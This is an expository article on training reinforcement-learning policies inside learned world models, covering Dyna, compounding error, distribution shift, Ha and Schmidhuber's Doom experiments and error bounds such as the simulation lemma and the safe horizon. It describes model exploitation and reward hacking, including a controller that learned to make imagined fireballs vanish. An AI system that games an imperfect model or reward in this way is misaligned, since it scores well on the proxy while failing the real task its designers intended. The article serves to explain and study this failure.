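# Training a policy in a learned world model, and what happens when imagined states differ from real ones

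## What it means to train a policy on imagined experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Most often it tries them in the environment where it will later work, such as a game or a warehouse floor. Alternatively, a neural network called a world model first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, and the program then does much or all of its practising on those predictions. During this practice, which researchers call imagined experience, a computer calculates one predicted situation after another. The method reduces the number of real trials needed, but the program learns to act well in the predicted environment, which may differ from the real one in ways that matter.

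### States, actions and rewards

A wheeled robot has to cross a room five metres wide to reach a charging dock. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position and heading and where the furniture stands. An *action* is a command to the wheels, such as "roll half a metre forward" or "turn left". After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number that the designers use to express the task. Here it is 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is the function that chooses an action based on what the robot observes or remembers. Running the policy step after step produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards called a *rollout*, or trajectory.

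The usual formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process. *Hallucinating Value* (2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a function that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the robot's current state and action, not on how it reached that state.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward according to how late it comes. Adding up the shrunken rewards gives the *discounted return*:

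G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9. On a clear floor, the robot reaches the dock in ten moves and gets the reward on the tenth, so the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If a table stands in the way and the detour takes sixteen moves, the return falls to 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. Discounting favours the quicker route even though the reward is the same. It also sets a rough limit on how far ahead rewards matter. This *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ), or ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

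Wheels slip and starting positions vary, so the same policy earns different returns from one run to the next. *Value* is the average return. It can describe a state, meaning the average return from there onwards under a given policy, or a whole policy, in which case it is written J(π). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the standard assumption that designers prefer policies with higher J.

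### The world model and its two uses

A world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, usually along with the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists what sets it apart from other predictors. Its output depends on the action, so it can predict what would happen if a robot turned left instead of right. A network that predicts the next camera frame without using the wheel command as input can't do this. A world model can also run on its own output for many steps, and its predictions are used to make decisions.

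In practice the robot receives camera images instead of its state. Each image consists of many thousands of numbers, and the table may be out of view behind the robot. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general arrangement, in which the agent (the program that acts) keeps an internal state, updates it after each action and observation, and passes it to the policy. In most modern world models this internal state is a *latent state*, a compact vector that represents the situation in place of raw images. The network learns to compute this vector as it learns to predict. The vector can leave out details such as the wallpaper pattern, but it should keep the table's legs. A network that learns only to reconstruct its images may keep the wallpaper and lose the legs, a risk that Zidan and colleagues trace back to early work on the subject.

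An imagined rollout starts from some state. The policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward. This repeats from each predicted state, for H steps in total. The discounted sum of the predicted rewards is an estimate of the return the policy would get, obtained without taking any real actions.

Such rollouts can be used in two ways. In *imagination training*, the policy practices on them. While the robot is parked overnight, a computer generates thousands of imagined crossings and adjusts the policy after each batch, without collecting new data from the real room. In the morning, the robot can drive without the model because the policy turns images directly into wheel commands. In *planning*, the robot uses the model each time it chooses a move. It stops while its computer tries several hundred candidate sequences of moves in the model and picks the one with the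 highest predicted return. The robot executes the first move, looks at the room again, and repeats the search. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call imagination training "background planning" and contrast it with "decision-time planning". They describe a decision-time planner as computing estimates for the current state and usually discarding them after it acts, whereas background planning keeps improving a stored estimate that covers many states. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies MuZero and PlaNet, two well-known systems from 2019, as decision-time planners. The two approaches overlap, since many planners search a few steps ahead and then rely on a stored value estimate for the rest.

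Planning requires computation at every step, which is feasible in a board game but may be too slow for a fast-moving robot. However, a planner observes the real environment between moves, so a bad prediction affects one decision and the next search starts from the real state. When a policy is trained in imagination, it learns from the same bad prediction, and the error stays in the policy until further training removes it.

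*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical reasons for training a robot on imagined experience instead of letting it practise in the room. Real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often a person has to supervise them and put everything back afterwards. A failed attempt may break something or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue. A learning method that needs a hundred thousand crossings is close to useless if each one takes a minute and some end with the robot hitting the table. An engineer could write a simulator by hand, but would have to know the relevant physics and put it into equations, whereas a learned model needs only recordings of what happened.

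### Dyna, the first full loop

The idea is older than deep learning. Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, developed a class of systems named Dyna in 1990 and 1991, and most later work follows their outline. The version in Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, has four parts: a policy, the world, a world model that imitates the world one step at a time, and an evaluation function e that stores an estimated value for each state. A switch connects the policy either to the world or to the model. The system then repeats this cycle:

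1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical.
2. Take a state x. For a real experience this is the current state; for a hypothetical one the system picks a state.
3. Let the policy choose an action a.
4. Obtain the next state y and the reward r, from the world or from the model.
5. If the experience was real, correct the world model with it.
6. Move e(x) closer to r + γe(y).
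7. Make action a more likely in x if r + γe(y) − e(x) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The quantity in step 7 measures how much better or worse the move turned out than the stored estimate. Steps 6 and 7 are the same for real and imagined experience, which is the central idea of the design.

The robot crossing the room shows what the hypothetical steps add. Suppose all evaluations start at zero and, to keep the sums easy, step 6 moves e(x) the whole way. The robot wanders until it rolls onto the dock from half a metre away. The surprise is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so that last position now has an evaluation of 1. All other evaluations are still zero. Without a model, the robot would have to cross the room again before the evaluation of the position one move further back could rise. With a model, a hypothetical move from that position gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a hypothetical move from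 the one behind it gives 0.81, and the evaluations can keep spreading back across the room without the robot moving. Sutton illustrated this with a small maze, using zero, ten or a hundred hypothetical steps for each real one.

The term *Dyna loop* has come to mean any cycle in which the policy acts in the real world, the new data retrain the model, and the policy trains further in the model. Sutton did not assume the model would be right. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes learned world models as "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect".

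Also in 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* paired two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. One learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The other learned to act using gradients passed back through those predictions.

### Three ways in which imagined and real states come apart

Suppose a command moves the real robot 50 centimetres, but the model predicts 52. This hardly matters for a single step. But in an *open-loop prediction*, where the model runs on its own outputs with no correction from real observations, the second step starts 2 centimetres too far along, and after ten steps the imagined robot is 20 centimetres ahead of the real one. This growth is called *compounding error*. The error can also grow suddenly. If the imagined robot clears a table leg that the real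 one clips, the two trajectories describe different events from then on. Observing the real room after every move would have kept the error at 2 centimetres.

Sutton's original loop largely avoids the problem, because the system picks a starting state for each hypothetical step instead of continuing from the model's last prediction. But a single wrong step can still do damage. If the model predicts an impossible next state, step 6 above still copies that state's evaluation into the evaluation of a real state. *Hallucinating Value* describes this as a pitfall of Dyna-style learning with imperfect models.

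*Policy-induced shift* comes instead from a change in where the robot goes, even though the room stays the same. Suppose the robot's first policy kept to the walls, so that all the model's data come from the bare floor there. Training then improves the policy, and the better policy heads straight across the middle of the room, where there is a thick rug. The data include no examples of wheels on a rug, so the model's very first prediction there may be wrong, before any error has had time to compound.

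A Dyna loop repairs this in time, since the robot drives onto the rug, gets stuck, and the model learns from it. The repair can cause new problems, two of which Schmidhuber described in 1990. When the controller pushes the model into a "new sub-domain", the network may overwrite what it learned about the old one. The controller may also keep repeating one action, so that the model gets no data on what the alternatives would have done. Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves, which requires a measure of distance between policies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one policy from another is zero when both give every action the same probability, and grows as the first comes to favour actions that the second would rarely take. A *reference-policy penalty* adds a term of this kind to the training loss, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a chosen earlier one.

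In *deployment shift*, the setting changes while the policy stays the same. Somebody waxes the floor or moves the dock, or the robot's left wheel wears down. A model that was perfectly accurate before the change may now be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that a skill can fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and that these changes may happen together, which makes it hard to tell what needs relearning. Sutton tested two kinds of change in mazes. In one maze, a wall eventually closes the short path and a longer path opens. In the other, a shortcut opens and the old route remains. The shortcut is harder to handle because a robot that keeps using its old route won't discover that its model is out of date. Sutton added a bonus to the learning rule, proportional to the square root of the time since the system last tried an action in a given state, so that the system gradually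 becomes more inclined to retry actions it has neglected.

The three gaps often occur together, but an engineer can tell them apart by checking the model's one-step predictions against real recordings. If these predictions are accurate along the new policy's route and only long rollouts drift, the errors are compounding. If they are accurate near the walls but poor on the rug, the policy has reached states that the training data doesn't cover. If they have also become inaccurate near the walls, the room or the robot has changed.

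### Model exploitation

A learned world model may accidentally overestimate the return from some routes and underestimate the return from others. Training keeps these errors from cancelling out because it compares many ways of behaving and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, which tends to favor routes whose return the model overestimates.

The timid policy rarely touched the table in the middle of the room, so the model's training data contains few collisions, and the model predicts that a robot driving at the table comes out on the other side. In the model, the straight path through the table takes ten moves and has a value of 0.39, while the detour takes sixteen and has a value of 0.21. Imagination training therefore settles on the straight path. In the real room, the robot runs into the table and stays there, with a return of zero, while the detour would still have earned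 0.21. This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors and does worse in reality. It requires no intent, because optimisation favours any behaviour that raises predicted return, even if the prediction is wrong. A low average error doesn't rule it out, since the model may be accurate over the rest of the floor.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a formal definition. Let J be a policy's value in the real environment and Ĵ its value in the model. The model is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies and a given task, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

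J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The detour is π and the drive through the table is π′. This definition concerns rankings, and it is in one way looser than the everyday sense of the term: a reversed pair makes the model exploitable whether or not any training run ever finds it. It also leaves harmless errors aside. A model that puts every value 10% too high is inaccurate, yet it ranks all policies correctly, and training in it would lead to the right choice. (Theorems that bound the damage usually start from the size of the errors instead.)

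Alver and Precup call a model performance-resembling if, for every pair of policies in a given set, whenever one does at least as well as the other in the model, it also does at least as well in reality. Each policy added to the set adds comparisons that the model has to get right, so fewer models qualify as the set grows. A model that correctly ranks two cautious routes along the wall may misrank some of the routes that a longer training run would try.

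## The 2018 experiments: an agent trained inside its own model

Sutton tried his first Dyna systems on small mazes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used two video games that the agent sees only as images, and for one of them they trained the policy entirely in a learned model before letting it play the actual game. Their paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, is better known by the title of its longer version, *World Models*. Although both "real" environments are computer games, they can stand in for reality because the model learned only from recorded frames and actions, without access to the games' code.

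### An image compressor, a predictor and a tiny controller

The agent has three parts, called V, M and C, which learn one after the other.

V, for vision, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and learns by rebuilding the image from it. It takes one frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours (12,288 numbers) and outputs a latent vector z, which has 32 numbers in the racing game and 64 in the shooting game. V learns without any information about the task, so it can keep the wrong details. In the shooting game it reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on the side walls, and in the racing game it lost road tiles that the driver needs to see.

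M, for memory, is a recurrent network. At each step it receives the current z, the action a and its own hidden state h, a vector that carries information forward from earlier frames. It outputs a probability distribution over the next latent vector:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

For each number in z, this distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight. To generate a next state, the computer picks one curve for each number at random according to the weights and draws a value from it. The mixture helps with events that either happen or don't, such as a monster throwing a fireball, because a prediction that averaged the two outcomes would match neither.

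The controller, C, is the policy. It computes an action as a weighted sum of its inputs, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b, where W and b are the parameters adjusted in training. C has 867 parameters in the racing game and 1,088 in the shooting game, which omits b, while V and M together have roughly five million and six million, respectively. Ha and Schmidhuber trained C with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which needs only final scores. In each generation, 64 candidate controllers play 16 rollouts each, and the method then draws the next 64 candidates from around the weights that scored best.

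In the racing game, a car has to cover as many tiles of a randomly generated track as it can in the least time. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of random driving, trained V and M on them, and then evolved C entirely in the real game, using the model only to supply C's inputs. With z alone, C scored 632 ± 251 (mean ± standard deviation) over 100 tracks and wobbled on corners. Adding a layer of units to C raised the score to 788 ± 141. Without that layer but with both z and h, C scored 906 ± 21, above the 900 average that counts as solving the game. M's memory evidently holds useful information about what comes next, but this result doesn't show whether M is good enough to practise in.

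### Practising Doom without the game

The second game, Take Cover, runs on VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay put. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). The game counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive rollouts exceeds 750. A random policy averages 210.

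Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play and trained V and M on them. This time M also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, and an imagined rollout ended when the predicted probability of death passed 50%. M could therefore fully replace the game during the controller's training. It took an action and returned the next state, and the score was the number of steps before the predicted death. The controller evolved against M alone. Each z that M generated went straight to the controller, so this phase used no images. The finished controller then played the real game, where V encoded the actual frames and M ran alongside to supply h.

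If random play lasts 210 steps on average, the recordings contain about 2.1 million real steps. Each generation of the evolutionary search plays 1,024 imagined rollouts, or about 900,000 steps if each lasts 900. After three generations, the controllers have practised on more imagined steps than there are real steps in M's training data.

### Movements that put out fireballs

In the first experiments, the search produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters in the model from ever firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. M had learned a false connection between the agent's movements and the monsters' behaviour, and the evolutionary search favoured controllers that exploited it.

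This is model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the actual game, usually because it visits states far from the training data. They give no separate game score for the controller that extinguished fireballs, so their description is the only evidence that it failed there. They did measure the gap between model and game in later tests at different noise settings.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learning systems, classes this case as a weakness of the environment rather than a badly specified reward. The distinction affects the remedy, because time survived was a sound measure of the task and rewriting the reward would not have restored the missing fireballs.

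### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber tried making the model noisier as a remedy. They used a temperature setting, τ, which Ha and Eck (2017) had used in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* to vary a similar network's drawings. Temperature changes how the computer samples from M's predictions without changing M's learned weights. It raises each curve's weight in the mixture, π, to the power 1/τ, rescales these mixture weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each curve's variance by τ. At τ = 1, the samples follow the distribution M learned. As τ approaches 0, the most likely outcome occurs every time, and above 1, unlikely outcomes become more frequent.

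Suppose M gives a weight of 5% to the monster firing now and 95% to it holding still. At τ = 1.15 the chance of firing rises to about 7%, and at 1.30 to about 9%. At τ = 0.1 it drops to less than one in a trillion, so the monster practically never fires.

Noise makes exploitation harder because an exploit often depends on a precise sequence of states. The controller has to steer M into a condition where fireballs fade, and random disturbances keep pushing M out of it. To score well despite the disturbances, a controller needs a way of moving, such as dodging, that works across many slightly different versions of the game. The higher temperature also brings back fireballs to which M assigns a low probability, but it can't bring back anything M has given a probability of zero. If a model gives a robot no chance of colliding with a table, raising π to a different power leaves that chance at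 zero.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 rollouts of the real game:

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the game | Game average minus model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | −1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | −1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | −277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | +174 |
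| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | +21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers score almost perfectly in the model but do about as badly as random play in the game. (The table puts the τ = 0.1 controller slightly below random play, but the spreads are so wide that the difference could easily be chance.) At τ = 0.1 the model is nearly deterministic, and its monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does, so this controller, unlike the fireball-extinguishing one, didn't need a loophole to score well. Almost any controller survives to the end, so the search can't use the scores to pick out controllers that dodge well. A large gap between the two scores can therefore come from a policy that found a loophole, or from a model that fails to reproduce the part of the task worth learning.

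Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature τ rises, while scores in the game peak at 1.15. Choosing the temperature by the model's scores would have led to 0.10, the worst setting in the game. Finding the best temperature therefore took tests in the real game, even though no controller trained there. At 1.15 the controller scores higher in the game than in the model because the noisy model is harder than the game. At 1.30 the average game score is almost a third lower than at 1.15, but results vary much less from one rollout to the next.

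Wellmer and Kwok (2021) independently reproduced part of these results in *Dropout's Dream Land*. They trained controllers in their own model of Take Cover without adjusting the temperature, and the controllers scored 849 ± 499 in the game, close to the 868 in the table. They report in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their own remedy was dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's connections. They drew a new selection at every step, so the model kept changing as the controller trained, and the controller's score in the game rose to 933 ± 552. This worked only if the model had also been trained with dropout. When they applied dropout to a model trained without it, the score fell to 339 ± 90 because the disturbance changed the task itself.

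Wellmer and Kwok also trained controllers for the racing game entirely inside the model. The plain version scored 388 ± 157 on real tracks. Adding a little random noise to z raised the score to 442 ± 171, adding more lowered it to 180 ± 132, and using dropout gave 610 ± 267. On a nearly identical version of the game, the dropout model predicted held-out recordings less accurately than the plain model but was better for training controllers. More than one experiment therefore supports some randomness in the model, although the 1,092 at τ = 1.15 is still a single group's result.

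### Access to the model's memory

Ha and Schmidhuber give a further reason why their controller could exploit M so easily. Of the 1,088 numbers that the Doom controller receives, 64 describe the current frame (z) and 1,024 come from M's memory. In the real game, those 1,024 numbers summarize what has happened so far, and the variables that decide when a monster fires stay inside the game program. Imagined practice has no separate game program, so M's memory, z and the next action determine the odds of everything that follows. The controller can therefore read the full internal state of its environment, and because each action feeds into M's next hidden state, it can also learn to steer that state.

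It is unclear how much the controller's access to h contributed to the exploits. Ha and Schmidhuber compared controllers with and without h only in the racing game, where h greatly improved the driving. Hiding h in Doom might have prevented some exploits, but it would also have deprived the controller of information it needs to dodge. M's errors would have remained, and a controller that sees only z could still find a movement that happens to suppress fireballs.

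### Collecting new data

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a Dyna-style loop: collect whole rollouts with the current controller in the real environment, retrain M on them, retrain the controller inside M, and repeat until the agent solves the task. A controller that tries to extinguish fireballs in the real game gets hit, and the recordings of those deaths provide training examples for M that were missing from random play. The loop would not have helped with the failure at τ = 0.1, where the sampling suppresses fireballs that M has already learned about.

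*World Models* also proposes a way to make the new data more informative. M's prediction error is high in unfamiliar situations, so rewarding the controller for that error during real play could lead it to seek out situations that M predicts badly. Ha and Schmidhuber left all of this to future work, since a single pass was enough for their two games. They also warned that a network of M's size may lack the capacity to store everything collected over many rounds, and may forget older material as it learns new material.

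Others ran such loops within about a year. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) used 15 rounds, training the model for a long time in the first and more briefly in later ones to extend it to new situations. *Iterative Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Simulations in the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2019) alternated live play with simulated practice until the agent had solved a series of tasks.

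### One small game and random play

Take Cover suits this method unusually well. The agent has three moves and stays in one room, and the game looks much the same after a thousand steps as after a hundred. A random policy meets fireballs from the start and sometimes dodges them by accident, so 10,000 random rollouts cover most of what a skilled player will encounter. In a game with locked doors or later levels, random play would never reach the states that matter, and M would have to generate them without having trained on any examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policy-induced shift over a long course of improvement, or about whether training in imagination works in something as large as the ten-hero battle game discussed later.

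The Doom experiment doesn't show a saving in real experience either. Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller in the actual game, so we don't know whether doing so would have taken more than the 2.1 million real steps they recorded.

The racing game results are a better reason not to generalise from Doom. Wellmer and Kwok trained their model on recordings of an expert that averaged 885 points, with random actions mixed in, and the controller that practised in the plain model scored 388. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which had learned from random recordings but practised on the real track, had scored 906. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but good recordings were not enough to make the model a substitute for the track.

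## How far an inaccurate model can be trusted: theorems and short rollouts

Ha and Schmidhuber had to test their controllers in the real game to find out which temperature worked. Theory can give a partial answer before any such test. If a model's one-step errors never exceed a known size, the simulation lemma limits how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in reality. This limit loosens quickly as the effective horizon grows, and for long horizons it allows almost any error. The theorems are therefore more useful as advice on how to use a model than as a guarantee. The best-known method to come out of them, from 2019, runs the model for only a few steps at a time, always starting from a state that occurred in the real environment.

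### From a wrong step to a wrong value

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. The lemma needs a measure of one-step error. For each state and action, the environment and the model each have a probability for every possible next state. The *total variation distance* between the two is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If a robot's wheels slip 3% of the time and the model gives slipping a probability of 2%, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. To keep the argument short, suppose that the model gets the rewards exactly right and that they lie between 0 and 1. No state can then have a value above 1/(1−γ).

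Now fix a policy. Let P and P̂ be the next-state probabilities under that policy in reality and in the model, and V and V̂ the corresponding values. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other removes the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) then splits the difference into two sums:

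V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum with P − P̂ is the damage from one wrong prediction. At most a share δ of the probability lies in the wrong place, and swapping the best possible state for the worst costs at most 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most γδ/(1−γ). The remaining sum is an average of value gaps one step later. If D is the largest gap in any state, it is at most γD. Therefore

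D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

This is the simulation lemma. The effective horizon appears twice in the bound because a single wrong step can lose all the reward that would have followed, and the policy may take such a step at any point in the horizon. If the model's predictions of each reward are also off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1−γ).

When γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, a policy's value in the model is within 0.9 of its real value, on a scale that runs to 10. When γ is 0.99 and δ is still 0.01, the bound is 99 on a scale that runs to 100, so it rules out almost nothing.

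Lobel and Parr show that much of this looseness comes from the proof. Each pass through the recursion allows the model to misplace another δ of the total probability, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap between the real and imagined distributions over states instead. After one step the two distributions agree on at least 1−δ of their probability, and after t steps on at least (1−δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01 they still share at least 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200, whereas simply adding up the errors would leave no overlap after 100. The reward at risk at step t is at most the part that the distributions don't share, so the total gap is at most

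Σ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

With reward errors included, the numerator of the last fraction becomes 1−ε_R. For δ = 0.01 and exact rewards, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it exactly. Suppose a robot sits on a dock and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In reality it stays there forever, but in the model it has probability δ per step of sliding into a corner where it receives no reward. Its real value is 1/(1−γ), and its value in the model is 1/(1−γ(1−δ)). The error therefore works like heavier discounting. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the effective discount factor is about 0.98, which halves the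 effective horizon.

These bounds compare one policy's value in the model with its value in reality, but training picks a policy because it does well in the model. Lobel and Parr extend the result to that case. Let B be the bound on the gap. The best real policy scores at most B lower in the model than in reality. If training finds the optimal policy for the model, that policy scores at least as well there as the best real policy does, and at most B lower in reality than in the model. Its real value is therefore at most 2B below that of the best real policy. At δ = 0.01, 2B is 1.65 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, and 99.5 out of 100 for γ = 0.99.

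### Why an imperfect model almost always misranks something

A model with small errors can still rank two policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a reversal exploitation and gives a theorem on when it is unavoidable. The theorem applies to any set of policies with an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, a model avoids exploitation only if its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking or it assigns them all the same value.

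The argument concerns small adjustments to a policy. Suppose that making the robot one percentage point more likely to turn left at the door adds 3 units to the policy's real value, and making it one point more likely to slow down on the rug adds 1 unit. In the model, these changes add 2 units and 1 unit, so both still help, and the only error is in the size of the left turn's effect. If the left turn becomes 2 points more likely and slowing down 5 points less likely, the real value changes by 6 − 5 = +1 and the value in the model by 4 − 5 = −1, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

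A combination of this kind exists whenever the directions of steepest improvement in the model and in reality differ at all. Ruling it out therefore requires the two directions to coincide at every policy in the open subset. The paper then uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the directions of improvement for two such functions coincide throughout even one small region, the model and reality must rank all policies the same way.

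For the sets of policies it covers, the theorem rules out a model that differs from reality only in its ties, such as one that gives equal values to two routes whose real values differ. The theorem is therefore more than the tautology that a model that doesn't rank policies correctly must rank some incorrectly. Considering only sensible policies doesn't avoid the result, which holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

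The simulation lemma is more useful for comparing a short list of policies. Suppose an engineer has ten saved policies whose real values differ from one another by at least 2. If the lemma guarantees that each policy's value in the model is less than 1 away from its real value, the model must rank all ten correctly. Gradual training compares each policy with very similar ones, so their values are not spaced this far apart.

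### Exploitation and reward hacking

The definition of model exploitation adapts one from 2022, when Joar Skalse and colleagues called a pair of reward functions for the same environment hackable if some policy beats another under the first reward and loses to it under the second. In model exploitation, the reward stays fixed and the environment changes instead.

Any case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, in which a wrong reward reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. Suppose policy π has the higher value in reality and π′ has the higher value in the model. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the discounted number of times the policy visits it. If a new reward for each pair equals the discounted real visits of π′ minus those of π, it is positive where π′ visits more often and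 negative where π does. In the real environment, π′ therefore has the higher value under the new reward, while π still has the higher value under the original one.

The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives a point for pressing the left button and another gives a point for pressing the right button, regardless of the state. The two functions rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. But errors in predicting the next state can't reverse either ranking, because the next state doesn't affect the reward.

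Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for nearly any finite list of policies, a designer can find a reward that differs meaningfully from the true one but never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for models. Value depends linearly on rewards, which can be any number, but nonlinearly on transition probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. A designer therefore has less freedom to build a harmless substitute for the true model.

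### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are nearly inevitable, the paper also defines a version that ignores them. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Adding the two margins gives more than 2ε. The same sum equals the gap between model and reality for one policy plus the gap for the other, so it can't exceed 2B. If B is at most ε, no reversal of that size is possible. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

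H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The guarantee holds whenever 1/(1−γ) is no larger than H. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1,

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11,

which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. At this horizon values run from 0 to 11, so the tolerated reversal is about 9% of the range.

This is again the best possible result, and the example that shows it also illustrates exploitation. A robot earns 1 per step while it stays on a ledge and nothing after it falls off. In reality, keeping left is safe and keeping right carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, but the model swaps the two sides. At an effective horizon of 11, keeping left is really worth 11 and keeping right 10, and the model reverses these values. At any longer horizon, the difference is greater than 1.

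Longer horizons require far more accurate models. For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so an effective horizon of 100 requires a δ of about 0.0001. Even with a tolerance of 10, a tenth of the range, δ has to be about 0.001. The paper also gives a simpler, rougher rule that the effective horizon should stay below √(ε/δ).

These results have several limits when applied to real systems. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the full state. The exploitability theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be negligible and may never arise in training. The safe horizon is a sufficient condition, so training can also succeed beyond it. Policies for a ten-hero battle game, discussed later, transferred to the real game after training on imagined rollouts of 1,400 steps.

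The biggest problem is the worst-case δ. It is the maximum over all states and actions, including those no sensible policy would reach, and nobody can measure it from recordings. If a model lets the robot pass through a table that stops the real one, δ is 1, and H falls to 1+ε no matter how accurate the model is elsewhere. Total variation also ignores how far apart next states are. If the real robot always moves 50 centimetres and the model always predicts 52, the two distributions don't overlap, so this 2-centimetre error counts as much as sending the robot through a wall.

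### Measuring error by distance

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) measures model error as a distance, which suits positions and other continuous quantities. The dynamics error, ε_dyn, is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states, and the reward error, ε_rew, is the largest difference between the predicted and true rewards. The paper bounds the effect of each error separately, building on a 2018 analysis by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues that assumed the true reward was available.

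Small distances only stay harmless if the world responds smoothly. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be these constants for the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Suppose the imagined robot is already a distance e from the real one. Because it is in a different place, the policy may also choose a different action, by up to L_π·e. After the next step the distance is at most

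L_f(1+L_π)·e + ε_dyn.

Everything depends on the multiplier K = L_f(1+L_π). Take an ε_dyn of 2 centimetres. When K is 1, the robots can be 20 centimetres apart after ten steps, as in the earlier example of compounding error. When K is 0.5, they never get more than 4 centimetres apart. When K is 1.5, the limit after ten steps is more than two metres. Adding up the discounted effect on the reward gives

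|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π) ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γK)],

provided that γK is below 1.

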